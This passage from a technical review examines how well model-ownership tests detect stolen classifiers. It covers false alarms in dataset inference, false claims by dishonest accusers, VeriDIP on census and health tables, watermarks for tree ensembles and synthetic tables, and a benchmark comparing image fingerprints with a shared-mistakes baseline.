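Szyller and colleagues then repeated the split five times and added CIFAR-100. They used the official code for dataset inference and changed only how the images were divided. On CIFAR-10, they trained the victim on 25,000 images (half A), the innocent model on the other 25,000 (half B), and the old kind of control on the 10,000 test images, which also served as the public set. The table gives averages for ten revealed private images and label access.

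| Model | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Effect size | p-value | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (half A) | 87% | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 65% | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Innocent model (half B) | 87% | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 66% | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Old control (public set) | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 | 51% | −0.37 | 0.67 |

The test still clears the old control, but it wrongly flags the innocent model trained on half B as stolen. On CIFAR-100, this false accusation is borderline with ten images, but its statistical confidence increases as the owner reveals more.

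A stricter threshold would not obviously help. In the original evaluation, the two copies extracted on CIFAR-10 had effect sizes of 1.006 and 1.048 with label access, while the innocent model here has 1.14. On CIFAR-100, the extracted copies had 0.107 and 0.184, and the innocent model has 0.32. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different victims, but a threshold high enough to clear the innocent models would probably also clear many extracted ones.

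Szyller and colleagues tried two repairs on CIFAR-10. They gave the scorer more data, including some of half B, in case it had fitted the public images too closely, but the innocent model's p-value was still 10⁻¹¹. A larger scorer gave 10⁻⁷. They also found that a thief willing to lose some accuracy can train a stolen model that the label-access test fails to flag. They did not retest the version of the test that uses gradients.

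### What the proofs explain

The linear model behind dataset inference also leads to false alarms once the owner reveals only a few points. The original calculation averages over the entire training set. Szyller and colleagues replaced this with k revealed points and kept the threshold halfway between the averages expected for stolen and innocent models. The chance of accusing an innocent model is then

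1 − Φ( √(kD) / (2√(2m)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the original example, with m = 50,000 and D = 900, revealing 50 points gives a false alarm rate of about 37%.

More noise dimensions would lower this rate, but they can also make the classifier much less accurate. Szyller and colleagues consider a version of the model with a weak signal and comparatively strong noise, in which accuracy is at most 62% with 1,000 noise dimensions but can reach 99.9% with ten. With ten, revealing 10,000 of 50,000 private points still leaves a 30.9% chance of a false alarm, and revealing all 50,000 would leave about 13%. Both figures depend on the halfway threshold.

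The linear proof does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, though. In the linear model, an innocent classifier treats private and public points alike on average, so false alarms occur by chance and become rarer as k grows. On CIFAR-10, the evidence against the innocent model grew stronger with more points, up to the 100 that Szyller and colleagues tried, which is not what chance would produce.

For deep networks, they argue instead that two networks with the same architecture, trained on separate samples from one distribution, should have similar expected margins at any given point. They prove a bound on the difference that holds with probability at least one half, and conclude that the test cannot tell such models apart. The theorem concerns expectations under a suitably chosen distribution of weights, so the experiment is more direct evidence.

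Similarity to the victim also does not fully explain the result. The innocent model was trained on neither half A nor the test images. If both sets were random draws from the same distribution, its outputs on them should have been similar, and its p-values should have been scattered between 0 and 1. A systematic difference between the two sets, either in the images or in how the software handled them, would produce the pattern, and the scorer could have learned that difference along with the traces of training. None of these experiments isolates the cause, but the p-value did not match the actual false positive rate on a standard benchmark run with the official code.

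### How far a private dataset answers the objection

Maini and colleagues define the victim as someone who trains on private data, so one might reply that two halves of CIFAR-10 are an artificial case. Privacy does rule out one kind of false accusation. If the owner trained on public images, any competitor who used the same images would appear to have stolen the model, as happened with AlexNet and Inception V3. Even partial overlap is enough to cause this. In an SVHN experiment by Maini and colleagues, a model trained on a competitor's own images plus 30% of the victim's had a p-value of 0.008.

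But half A was private in the relevant sense, because the innocent model was never trained on it. The formal definition in the original paper also covers this case. It requires a false positive rate below α among classifiers trained on samples from the task's data distribution. That group includes a rival's model trained on fresh images of the same kind, which can be similar to the owner's images even if the owner keeps those secret.

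Szyller and Asokan answer the objection in much the same way. An owner can keep a dataset private but can hardly guarantee that nobody else has data with a similar distribution. For example, two companies might buy separate synthetic datasets that one vendor generated by the same process. Szyller and colleagues add that firms working independently in a narrow field may end up with similar data because they are modelling the same thing. They would restrict dataset inference to owners whose data have a definitively unique distribution.

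Uniqueness creates a difficulty of its own, since the owner still needs unseen images for comparison. If the private images are unusual and the public ones ordinary, a model could treat them differently without having learned from either. The owner would have to hold back part of the unusual data before training. Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, make this requirement explicit. They adapt the method to encoders, networks that return embeddings and have no class boundaries, by testing whether a suspect's embeddings of private images are statistically more typical than its embeddings of unseen ones. Their arbitrator must have test data from the same distribution as the victim's training data. (VeriDIP, a later method tested on tables as well as images, uses dataset inference as a point of comparison.)

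Controls should resemble the innocent models most likely to be accused, which are competitors' products built for the same task and often from similar data. A control should therefore be trained on fresh data from the same distribution as the victim's, without any of the private or public images used in the test, and should reach similar accuracy.

In a similar control in the original paper, Maini and colleagues trained an honest competitor on only the "extra" images from SVHN, with the ordinary test images as the public set. The test did not flag this model (p = 0.308), and revealing more images made it look more innocent, which shows that false alarms are not inevitable. However, the control covered only one model, and the extra images are a separate collection, so they may not match the victim's data as closely as a random half does.

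### When the owner is dishonest

All these errors occur with an honest owner. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines what a dishonest one could do. In its setting, the accuser gives a judge evidence, such as a set of inputs with expected answers, and the judge runs both the accuser's model and the suspect on it. A secure timestamp shows that the evidence existed before the suspect model did, so the accuser can't have invented it to fit that model. But the accuser still chooses the evidence. Classifiers trained for the same task share many weaknesses, so a dishonest accuser can register evidence that most of them would match, including models not yet trained.

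Liu and colleagues tested six methods, including the entangled watermark, DAWN and dataset inference. They set the threshold midway between the values suggested by innocent models and by copied ones. False claims succeeded under all six methods on CIFAR-10, on ten classes of ImageNet, and against Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. In dataset inference, the accuser supplies both the "private" data and the scorer, and the false claim against Rekognition scored 99.9 out of 100. Honest dataset inference had given Rekognition a score of 0, which is correct assuming that Amazon did not train on the owner's collection of celebrity faces.

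Their calibration also showed that dataset inference can score innocent models above copies. The judge can base a threshold on the highest score among innocent models or the lowest score among copies, and the lowest copy score should normally be the higher of the two. On CIFAR-10, however, the highest innocent score was 90.0 and the lowest copy score was 72.8, even though the copies were made by fine-tuning the victim on its own answers and were very similar to it. The order was also reversed on the other two datasets. In their slides for *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the false positives that dataset inference produces even when nobody cheats.

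Several remedies are possible, and dataset inference is hard to fit into most of them:

- The accuser could supply a cryptographic proof of having followed the prescribed procedure. For watermarks, such a proof cannot cover the initial choice of inputs. For fingerprints it would have to include the training of the model, at enormous cost. It does not work for dataset inference, because the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand.
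- The judge could generate the evidence. This suits many watermarks and fingerprints, although watermark owners would need the judge's help before every release. It fails for DAWN, whose evidence comes from customers' queries, and again for dataset inference. For DAWN, customers could instead sign their queries so that the owner cannot alter them later.
- Developers could make their models harder to mislead. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues found that this cut the match rate of a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%. The reduced rate was still above the 29% midway threshold they had set for the abstract-image watermark.
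- The judge could train several independent models and reject any evidence that flags them all as stolen.

*FIT-Print* (2025) later demonstrated false claims against three fingerprinting methods and proposes what it calls targeted fingerprints as a further remedy.

Training independent models is the most broadly applicable of these checks. It costs the judge money and requires suitable data, and an accuser who files enough claims might learn how to get past the judge's models, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting claims or charging for them. With dataset inference, the check could also lead the judge to reject an honest owner's claim. If the judge trained the independent models on half B of the split CIFAR-10, the test would probably flag them too, and the judge would have to throw out a truthful claim about half A.

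## Tabular data: VeriDIP on census and health records

Dataset inference measures how far an image must change before a model changes its answer, a method that does not transfer easily to tables. In Adult, a US census dataset, each record describes a person in 13 columns, and a model predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. A tester can raise someone's age slightly, but cannot change their occupation by a small amount. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *VeriDIP* that dataset inference cannot work directly on such data and designed a test that sends records to the model unchanged.

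Tabular models also memorise little. The network that Hu and colleagues trained on Adult classified 85.6% of its training records correctly and 84.8% of unseen ones, a gap of 0.8 points. Their other table, Health, holds physician records and insurance claims with 250 features, which a network uses to predict ten-year mortality. The gap there was 1.4 points, compared with about 12 on CIFAR-10. A model that behaves almost the same on training and unseen records reveals little about which ones it trained on. Both tables have only two classes, so two unrelated models that misclassify the same record always give the same wrong answer, which weakens any fingerprint built from shared mistakes.

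### From membership inference to a p-value

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular record was part of a model's training data. Researchers use it to measure how much private information a model leaks. For example, an outsider who can tell that a hospital trained its model on a certain person's record learns that this person was a patient there. Hu and colleagues use the same leak as a fingerprint. The victim model should leak something about the owner's private records, a copy should inherit part of that leak, and an independent model should show none of it.

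The simpler of their two attacks uses the loss, −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Models tend to have a lower loss on records they trained on. The attack calls a record a member with probability 1 − loss/B, where B is the largest possible loss. The fingerprint is the membership advantage:

advantage = share of private records called members − share of public records called members.

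An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A low loss can also mean that a record is easy for any model. The stronger attack corrects for this by setting a separate standard for each record. The owner trains auxiliary models, some with the record and some without it, and measures each one's confidence in the correct answer. If the suspect's confidence fits the models trained with the record better, the attack classifies the record as a member. This takes far more computing, but the owner knows in advance which records to test and can train the auxiliary models once. Both attacks need access to the suspect's output probabilities.

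To test a suspect, the owner draws n private and n public records and measures the advantage M. If the suspect is independent, M should be near zero, and the p-value is

p = 1 − Φ( M√n / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the attack's outputs on the two groups.

In this basic version, most of the randomly drawn records leave hardly any trace. The enhanced version looks for the few that do. The owner trains 100 auxiliary models, each on a random half of the data, so that about 50 have seen any given record and 50 have not. The owner then computes

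ratio = loss of models trained without the record / loss of models trained with it.

If models trained on a record give its correct answer a probability of 0.8 and models not trained on it give 0.2, the losses are 0.22 and 1.61, a ratio of about 7. The owner tests the suspect model on the records with the highest ratios.

Choosing records this way should not make an innocent model look stolen. Models tend to get these records wrong unless they trained on them, so under the simpler attack an innocent model should have a higher loss on them than on ordinary public records, making it look even less likely to be stolen.

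### The results on Adult and Health

Hu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and two forms of extraction on Adult, Health, CIFAR-10 and FMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In plain extraction, the thief trains a copy on only the victim's answers. In the other form, which they call distillation, the thief also uses the correct labels. On Adult and Health, every copy's accuracy was within 0.3 points of the victim's. The table shows how many private records the owner had to reveal to reach p = 0.01 with the stronger attack.

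| Suspect | Adult, basic | Adult, enhanced | Health, basic | Health, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself | 460 | 5 | 250 | 8 |
| Plain extraction | 800 | 6 | 2,500 | 28 |
| Distillation with correct labels | 1,600 | 70 | 2,200 | 125 |
| Fine-tuning | 430 | 5 | 200 | 6 |

In the first row, the basic version needs 460 records to recognise the victim itself on Adult. By the formula, the membership advantage is therefore at most about 0.08, which means guessing correctly whether a record was in the training data about 54% of the time. The simpler attack did worse. On Adult it failed for every suspect, including the victim, even with chosen records, and on Health it needed between 81 and 148 chosen records. On the two image datasets, five chosen images were enough to detect every kind of theft with either attack.

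The number of records matters because the owner must show them to the suspect's operator, and perhaps to an arbitrator or the public. The 2,500 records for Health are an eighth of the victim's training set. Revealing 28 is much better, although the method picks the people whose presence in the data is easiest to detect.

Strong privacy protection for the people in the training data also weakens the fingerprint. Hu and colleagues retrained the victim models with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. Smaller values of the parameter ε give stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, accuracy hardly changed, but the number of records needed to detect plain extraction rose from 6 to 35 on Adult and from 28 to 175 on Health. At ε = 0.1, the test could not verify any model, though the models also lost much of their usefulness.

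### How much the result depends on the thief

Every thief in these experiments held a random 40% of the victim's private training set, 6,000 records for Adult and 8,000 for Health, and trained the copy on those. On average, the copy had therefore trained directly on 40% of the private records that the owner later tested. It would leak some information about those records even if the victim's answers revealed nothing about them.

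As a rough estimate, suppose a copy memorises its own 40% as strongly as the victim memorises the whole set, and inherits nothing else. Its membership advantage would be 0.4 times the victim's. The number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so the owner would need 1/0.4² = 6.25 times as many as for the victim. In the basic version, copies made by plain extraction needed 10 times as many records on Health and 1.7 times as many on Adult. The overlap alone could therefore explain the whole trace on Health and roughly half of it on Adult.

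An evaluator could separate the two explanations by extracting copies with fresh records, or by training a model on the same 40% without querying the victim. Hu and colleagues report neither test. Their experiment supports the claim that an owner can recognise a thief who has much of the data as well as the model's answers, such as a former employee. It is much weaker evidence that an owner can recognise a thief who can only query the model, such as a customer.

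The evidence on innocent models is better than in the original evaluation of dataset inference. Hu and colleagues trained 50 victims and 50 independent models per dataset, and for both tables the independent models used separate records from the same source. The independent models' advantages clustered near zero, clearly apart from the victims'. Dataset inference failed a similar control on CIFAR-10. But the results don't justify the conclusion that the false positive rate is 0. Even no false alarms among 50 models would be consistent with a rate of up to 5.8%. The published p-values are also averages over repeated draws from as few as ten models, and averaging can hide an occasional false alarm.

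Hu and colleagues compared VeriDIP with dataset inference only on the two image datasets, and only at recognizing the victim model itself, not copies of it. This comparison is narrower than their claim of superior performance suggests. With ten private images from CIFAR-10, both methods gave p-values of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, but dataset inference needed 10,000 queries and VeriDIP needed ten. They ran no other method on the tabular data, so their results don't show whether a simpler test would have done as well.

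The p-values themselves call for some care:

- Hu and colleagues describe the p-value as the probability that the suspect is not a stolen copy, which is not what a p-value measures.
- They print the formula in two forms, one with n where the other has √n. The square root is the standard result, and their measurements fit it. Plain extraction on Adult reached p = 0.01 with 800 records. For 2,000 records the square root predicts about 10⁻⁴, which is the value they report, while the other form predicts about 3 × 10⁻⁹.
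- With very few records, the result leans heavily on the normal curve. A test that only ranked ten private and ten public images could never give a p-value below about 5 × 10⁻⁶, even if every private image came out on top. Hu and colleagues report 10⁻⁹ for an FMNIST victim tested with ten images.

### Later tests of extracted tabular models

Few researchers have since extracted a tabular model and tried to trace it. Godinot and colleagues note that most of the fingerprinting literature considers image classifiers. Research on the extraction attack itself continues. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracted classifiers across six tabular datasets and five model families, but scored the copies only by how often they agreed with the victim model.

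In *LiteGuard*, Yang and colleagues tested fingerprints on two tables that contain only numbers. For each table they used 100 independent models and 91 stolen ones: the victim and 15 variants from each of six procedures. One table, CASP, contains protein measurements from which a network predicts a single quantity. The AUROC on CASP was at least 0.978 for each of the five procedures that alter the victim's weights but 0.534 for distillation, barely above chance, so the overall AUROC of 0.902 obscures the failure on distilled copies. MetaV, an earlier method, scored 0.520 on those copies.

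On California Housing, by contrast, *LiteGuard* reached 0.991 for distilled copies. The victim was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce whole records. It returns a value for every column, so each output probably passes more of the victim's peculiarities to the copy than a single predicted number does. The CASP result might also improve if the fingerprints were built using more models, including distilled copies. Yang and colleagues used only one victim and one independent model, along with snapshots from their training.

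Watermarks with random labels don't require small changes to the inputs, so they work on tables. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) tested one on ISOLET, which describes recordings of spoken letters by 617 numbers, and on UCI-HAR, which has 561 features from smartphone motion sensors. The paper mainly studies classifiers that store one very long vector per class, but it includes ordinary neural networks for comparison. The owner trains the model on 50 random vectors with random labels. The thief is more realistic than the one in *VeriDIP* because it queries the owner's model with a separate fifth of the data, which the owner never used for training.

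The neural networks kept all 50 labels after fine-tuning. Extracted copies agreed with the victim on more than 90% of ordinary inputs, but on average they matched only 3.0 of these labels for ISOLET and 7.7 for UCI-HAR, close to the 1.9 and 8.3 expected by chance. Copies of the other classifiers also failed the test in all three repetitions. The explanation is the same as for backdoor marks on images.

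With random labels, the owner can calculate the false positive rate, so that rate has a firmer basis than VeriDIP's. In 36,000 trials per dataset with unrelated keys, a threshold of p < 0.01 flagged 0.28% of trials on ISOLET and 0.55% on UCI-HAR, compared with the 0.29% and 0.57% the formula predicts. Chance matches are much more common with only two classes, as in Adult, so an owner would need 34 matches out of 50 to pass that threshold, compared with 7 on ISOLET.

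### Trees and foundation models

Practitioners often prefer other models to neural networks for tabular data. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient-boosted trees led tabular prediction for most of the past decade. These models add up many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Ownership tests for trees exist, but they do not cover extraction.

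*Watermarking Decision Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2024) presents a watermark for random forests, in which many separately trained trees vote. The owner chooses a secret set of records and a string of bits, one for each tree, then trains each tree to classify those records correctly if its bit is 0 and incorrectly if its bit is 1. The tester needs every tree's answer to read the mark. The method also assumes that the thief leaves the model unmodified, whereas an extracted copy may have a different number of trees or none.

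In *Robust Watermarking on Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Chung, Lao and Zhao (2025) watermark a boosted model by changing its answers on selected records. They checked on six datasets whether the marks survive further training, but not whether they carry over to a copy. They also trained models with other software on a table of handwritten digits and found that these unrelated models shared many of the original's mistakes, so they teach the model a different wrong answer instead of using its existing errors as the mark. Nobody appears to have published an ownership test on extracted tree ensembles.

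Tabular foundation models, a newer competitor to trees, train on many tables. Each query then includes a small labelled table, which the model uses to predict the missing labels without further training. Wahdany and colleagues test whether a given table was in such a model's training data. They alter the table in 20 ways, such as by corrupting some labels, and combine 678 measurements of how the predictions change, because single signals such as the loss proved weak.

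On SAP-RPT-1-OSS, one of four models tested, an auditor who already knew some of the training tables reached an AUROC of 0.994. The same procedure scored 0.689 on a model that had trained on none of those tables, so part of the result came from differences between the training tables and the tables used for comparison. An outside data owner, who knew only tables the model had not used, reached 0.652. Two of the four models gave results near chance for both the auditor and the data owner.

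Wahdany and colleagues also trained a model on artificial tables that kept only the column distributions and pairwise correlations of real tables, and still found a trace of the real ones. A match may therefore reflect a table's general statistics, which a competitor's data could share. These tests examined the use of data and did not include models copied by extraction.

### Watermarks in generated tables

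Organisations that cannot share sensitive records sometimes use a generative model to produce an artificial table with similar statistics, and release that instead. In this case, a thief would steal the table rather than a model. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, mark such tables by generating several candidates and keeping the one that scores highest on a special function. They report that their method has the best detectability among existing methods. But Che, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *RaMark*, argue that a thief can erase marks of this kind by training a new generator on the marked table and sampling a fresh one. The new generator learns how the records are distributed, but not the rule used to select them.

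RaMark places the mark in the distribution itself. The owner keeps two perpendicular directions, e₁ and e₂, and a frequency secret. For each record x, written as a list of numbers, the tester computes

u = ⌊ (x · e₁) / β ⌋ / s and v = x · e₂,

where β sets the width of the bins, s rescales them and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The tester averages v within each bin and checks whether the averages, taken in order of u, rise and fall as a wave at the secret frequency. To plant the wave, the owner steers the generator while it produces the records. A second generator that imitates the distribution accurately should reproduce the wave, and Che and colleagues prove that removing it is likely to make the data less useful. In their tests on two real tables, the mark survived retraining much better than those of seven other methods.

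Retraining a generator resembles extraction, since in both cases the copy inherits only what it is trained to reproduce. But the suspect here is a table, which the tester can inspect directly. RaMark cannot recognise a copied classifier, because a classifier learns to predict a label and need not reproduce the distribution of the records. It also works only on continuous columns, so it cannot mark occupation or marital status.

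Che and colleagues simulated 100,000 owners, each with a separate key, and required the test to identify the right one. This requires a very low false alarm rate, because if each key had a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching an unmarked table, about one owner would match it by luck. RaMark's score is based on the probability that random noise would produce a wave that strong, but the columns of a real table are not random noise.

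## Image fingerprints against a simple baseline: ModelReuse and SACBench

Researchers have published far more fingerprints for image classifiers than for tabular models, but most teams tested their method on stolen and innocent models they had made themselves. Godinot and colleagues (AAAI 2025) ran four published fingerprints on the same models and added a simple baseline, which checks whether a suspect model repeats the victim's mistakes. The baseline did about as well as the best of the four fingerprints on two of the three datasets and better on the third.

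Godinot and colleagues find it partly true that the published methods are needlessly complicated and that the models in the test were too easy to tell apart.

### Two collections of models

The study used two existing model collections, with the weights their makers released. In *ModelDiff*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built ModelReuse from two public ImageNet networks, a ResNet18 and a smaller MobileNetV2. They adapted each network to recognise 102 kinds of flower (Flower102) or 120 breeds of dog (SDog120), retraining the last 10% of the layers, the last 50%, or all of them. From each of the twelve resulting classifiers, they made three pruned versions, a quantized version, a distilled copy and a "stolen" copy.

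The distilled copy has the victim's architecture and learns from its internal features, which a customer never sees. The stolen copy has a different architecture and learns only from the victim's outputs, so it is an extracted model. Li and colleagues also trained 28 models from scratch. They formed each independent pair by taking a related pair and replacing one member with a model trained from scratch or derived from the other public network.

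The second collection, which Godinot and colleagues call SACBench, comes from *Are You Stealing My Model?* (Guan, Liang and He, 2022). Guan and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images into equal halves, one for the owner and one for the thief. A thief who has the owner's weights fine-tunes them, prunes them or transfers them to a related task. Without the weights, the thief extracts a copy by querying the owner's model with the thief's half of the images.

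In this extraction, the thief can learn from the victim's probabilities, from its labels, or from its labels followed by adversarial training, which adds small worst-case distortions to the images while keeping the victim's labels. Adversarial training shifts the decision boundary where many fingerprints measure it. For each extraction attack, Guan and colleagues trained 20 models, five in each of four architectures. They also trained 20 innocent models, five per architecture.

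### Queries, representation and detection

Godinot and colleagues divide every fingerprint into three parts. The owner chooses the inputs to send (queries), converts the models' answers into a form that can be compared (representation), and decides whether the victim's and the suspect's results are close enough to justify an accusation (detection). Detection usually means comparing a distance with a threshold, although some methods train a classifier instead.

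| Method | Queries | What the owner compares |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | points just across the victim's decision boundary | predicted labels |
| ModelDiff | ordinary images, each paired with a distorted version | how far the output moves within each pair |
| SAC | images the victim misclassifies, or spliced images | how similar the outputs are for every two images |
| ZestOfLIME | images with patches masked out | weights of simple local models |
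| Baseline | images the victim misclassifies | predicted labels |

IPGuard, by Cao and colleagues, searches for its queries by gradient descent. It picks two classes, i and j, starts from an input in class i, and changes the input x to minimise

R( Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k ) + R( max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x) ),

where Z is the victim's raw score for a class, t runs over the remaining classes, and R turns negative numbers into zero. The sum reaches zero when class j beats class i by at least k and no third class beats i. The point then lies a little way inside class j, next to the boundary with i. With a larger k, the label is more likely to survive changes to the victim's weights, but an innocent model is also more likely to agree with it. The owner collects 100 such points and counts matching labels.

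Cao and colleagues tested the method only on derived models. Their 80 innocent models for CIFAR-10 included ten random forests with about 40% accuracy and ten small networks with about 65%. The victim's accuracy was 91%, so these twenty models were easy to tell apart from a copy of it.

ModelDiff was designed for suspects that may do a different job from the victim. The owner starts with ordinary images x₁, …, xₙ and distorts each into xᵢ′, choosing distortions that change the victim's output strongly and in varied ways. The fingerprint of a model f is the list of distances

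vᵢ = 1 − cos( f(xᵢ), f(xᵢ′) ),

and the owner compares the victim's list with the suspect's, again by cosine. A flower classifier and a dog classifier have no classes in common, but each of them reacts strongly to some distortions and weakly to others, so the two lists can still be compared.

SAC, the method of Guan and colleagues, extends this from chosen pairs to all pairs. For n queries with output vectors o₁, …, oₙ, it fills a table with the entries C(i, j) = cos(oᵢ, oⱼ) and computes

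distance = Σ | C_victim(i, j) − C_suspect(i, j) | / n².

A small distance suggests theft. With 100 queries, the table covers 4,950 different pairs of images. If the service returns only labels, the owner replaces each label with a vector that puts most of its weight on the chosen class. Each entry then depends only on whether two images received the same label, so the test compares how the two models group the images. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) applies the same comparison to face recognition.

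Unrelated models group easy images in much the same way, so one version of SAC, SAC-w, uses only images that both the victim and several copies extracted by the owner misclassify. SAC-m uses images made by pasting a patch of one picture into another, and needs no extracted copies.

*A Zest of LIME* (Jia et al., 2022) introduces ZestOfLIME, which relies on a tool for explaining predictions. According to *Bad Citrus* (2022), the owner divides reference images from the training set into patches, alters some of the patches and records how the model's answers change. A linear model fitted to those answers shows how much each patch matters. The owner joins the weights of all the linear models into one list per network and compares the lists by cosine distance. This takes between 1,000 and 128,000 queries.

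Because the parts are separable, Godinot and colleagues could test about 100 new combinations of them. Many did worse than the originals. Changing the queries helped most. On ModelReuse, IPGuard caught ten percentage points more stolen models when its search started from images the victim misclassifies. Most methods stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries, and SAC and ModelDiff sometimes got worse between 100 and 400. Godinot and colleagues suspect that similarities among the queries start to dominate the comparison, for both stolen and innocent models.

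### Why shared mistakes are informative

The baseline, the Anna Karenina Heuristic, takes its name from the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike and unhappy ones differ. Similarly, classifiers that label an input correctly all give the same label, but those that get it wrong can give different ones.

Their Proposition 1 makes this precise for a single query. Let e be the victim's error rate, e′ the suspect's, and δ the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers. The owner draws one input at random from those the victim gets wrong. If the suspect is an exact copy, it repeats the mistake and the test always flags it. If it is a different model, then

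probability that the query clears it ≥ (δ − e′) / e.

To prove this, Godinot and colleagues split the disagreements by whether the victim is right. When the victim is right and the suspect disagrees, the suspect must be wrong, so these cases make up at most a share e′ of all inputs. The remaining disagreements, at least a share δ − e′ of all inputs, occur where the victim is wrong. The victim is wrong on a share e of all inputs, so dividing by e gives the formula.

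Suppose the victim is right on 90% of inputs, the suspect is right on 92%, and they disagree on 12%. Out of 100 inputs, the suspect is wrong on 8, so the victim is right in at most 8 of the 12 disagreements. At least 4 disagreements must then fall among the victim's 10 mistakes, so a query drawn from those mistakes clears an innocent suspect with probability at least 0.4. A query drawn at random from all inputs would clear it with probability 0.12.

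The true probability in this example is higher still. The models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, and they agree on the mistakes they share. If they share n of the victim's 10 mistakes and the suspect's 8, they can disagree on at most 10 + 8 − 2n inputs. They disagree on 12, so n is at most 3. A query on one of the victim's mistakes therefore clears this suspect at least 7 times in 10.

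An owner can also query a suspect model with several inputs. An innocent model that repeats each mistake with probability 0.6, the worst case under the published bound, would repeat all of ten independently drawn mistakes about 0.6% of the time. It would agree with the victim on ten out of ten random inputs about 28% of the time. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several queries, but this reduces false alarms only if an innocent model repeats fewer than half of the victim's mistakes, which the 0.4 bound alone does not ensure.

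The proposition covers only exact copies. It treats every model that differs from the victim as innocent, including a fine-tuned copy, and it does not cover how many mistakes an extracted model inherits. The probability is over the draw of inputs for one given pair of models, so it is not a false positive rate.

The owner also needs labelled images to find the mistakes. The SACBench victim is 87.3% accurate, so collecting 100 mistakes takes nearly 800 images that it has not trained on. At 99% accuracy, it would take about 10,000. Guan and colleagues ran into this shortage when they had only 100 images to choose from. SAC restricted to the victim's own mistakes then had an AUROC of 0.88 on copies extracted from labels, the same as with ordinary images.

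### What each method catches

The main results give TPR@5% with 100 queries for the models from both collections combined. In the random sampling column, the owner sends ordinary images.

| Theft | IPGuard | ModelDiff | SAC | ZestOfLIME | Random sampling | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Quantization | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.0 |
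| Fine-tuning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Transfer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Pruning | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Extraction from probabilities | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Extraction from labels | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Extraction from labels, then adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.92 |

The methods now perform about equally well at detecting direct copies, quantized models and fine-tuned models, and even ordinary images are nearly enough to detect these. The methods differ on models made by extraction, especially extraction from labels.

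The fairest comparison in the table is between IPGuard and the baseline, because both use only labels and had 100 queries. On copies extracted from labels, the baseline caught 46% and IPGuard 12%. Images that a classifier naturally gets wrong were therefore better at revealing extraction than points that an optimiser had placed beside the boundary. A copy trained from scratch learns its own boundary, and nothing in its training makes it reproduce the fine detail of the victim's boundary where no query landed.

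ZestOfLIME was at a disadvantage because 100 queries is a tenth of the smallest budget it is meant to have. SAC scored higher than the baseline on all three kinds of extraction, but it normally compares probabilities, which a thief can withhold. Its three-point lead on extraction from probabilities is also too small to mean much, because each extraction rate is based on only a few dozen copies, and one or two of them could account for the difference. The published margins of error, mostly a few hundredths, come from repeating the test five times on the same models with different random seeds, so they do not show how the rates would change with new stolen models.

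SAC caught all of the adversarially trained copies but only 59% of those made by plain extraction from labels, even though adversarial training should make a copy harder to recognise. Godinot and colleagues call the ease of detecting the adversarially trained copies surprising. The gap arises at least partly because the two rows contain different models. Only SACBench includes adversarial training, while the row for plain extraction from labels also includes copies from ModelReuse. Guan and colleagues had reported a perfect AUROC for SAC on plain extraction from labels in SACBench, their own collection. If that result holds in the new test, SAC must have caught far fewer than 59% of the label-trained copies in ModelReuse.

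### Averages over different kinds of theft

In *ModelDiff*, Li and colleagues report 91.7% correctness on 144 related pairs, counting a pair as correct only if it scored higher than all 71 of its comparison pairs. ModelDiff got 132 pairs right, and the 12 it got wrong were exactly the extracted copies, so the average hides a complete failure on this kind of theft. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that stealing a model by extraction is almost the same as retraining it and that detecting it remains an open problem.

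The same happens in the newer results if the rates are averaged with equal weight for each kind of theft. IPGuard then detects 72% of stolen models overall, but it averages 99% on direct copies and the four kinds of derived model, and 26% on the three kinds of extraction. The baseline averages 98% on the first group and 72% on the second, and SAC averages 98% and 80%. All three methods are practically equal on models that contain the victim's weights, so adding such models to a benchmark raises their overall scores and brings them closer together. An evaluator could bring IPGuard's overall rate close to 99% just by adding more fine-tuned models.

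### Why SACBench suits SAC

Godinot and colleagues investigated why some methods did so much better on one collection than on the other by measuring, for each pair of models, the share of the victim's mistakes that the suspect does not repeat. On this measure, the stolen and innocent models form two fairly distinct groups in SACBench but overlap heavily in both parts of ModelReuse. SAC and the baseline both query images that the victim gets wrong, so they measure the same trait that separates the two groups in SACBench.

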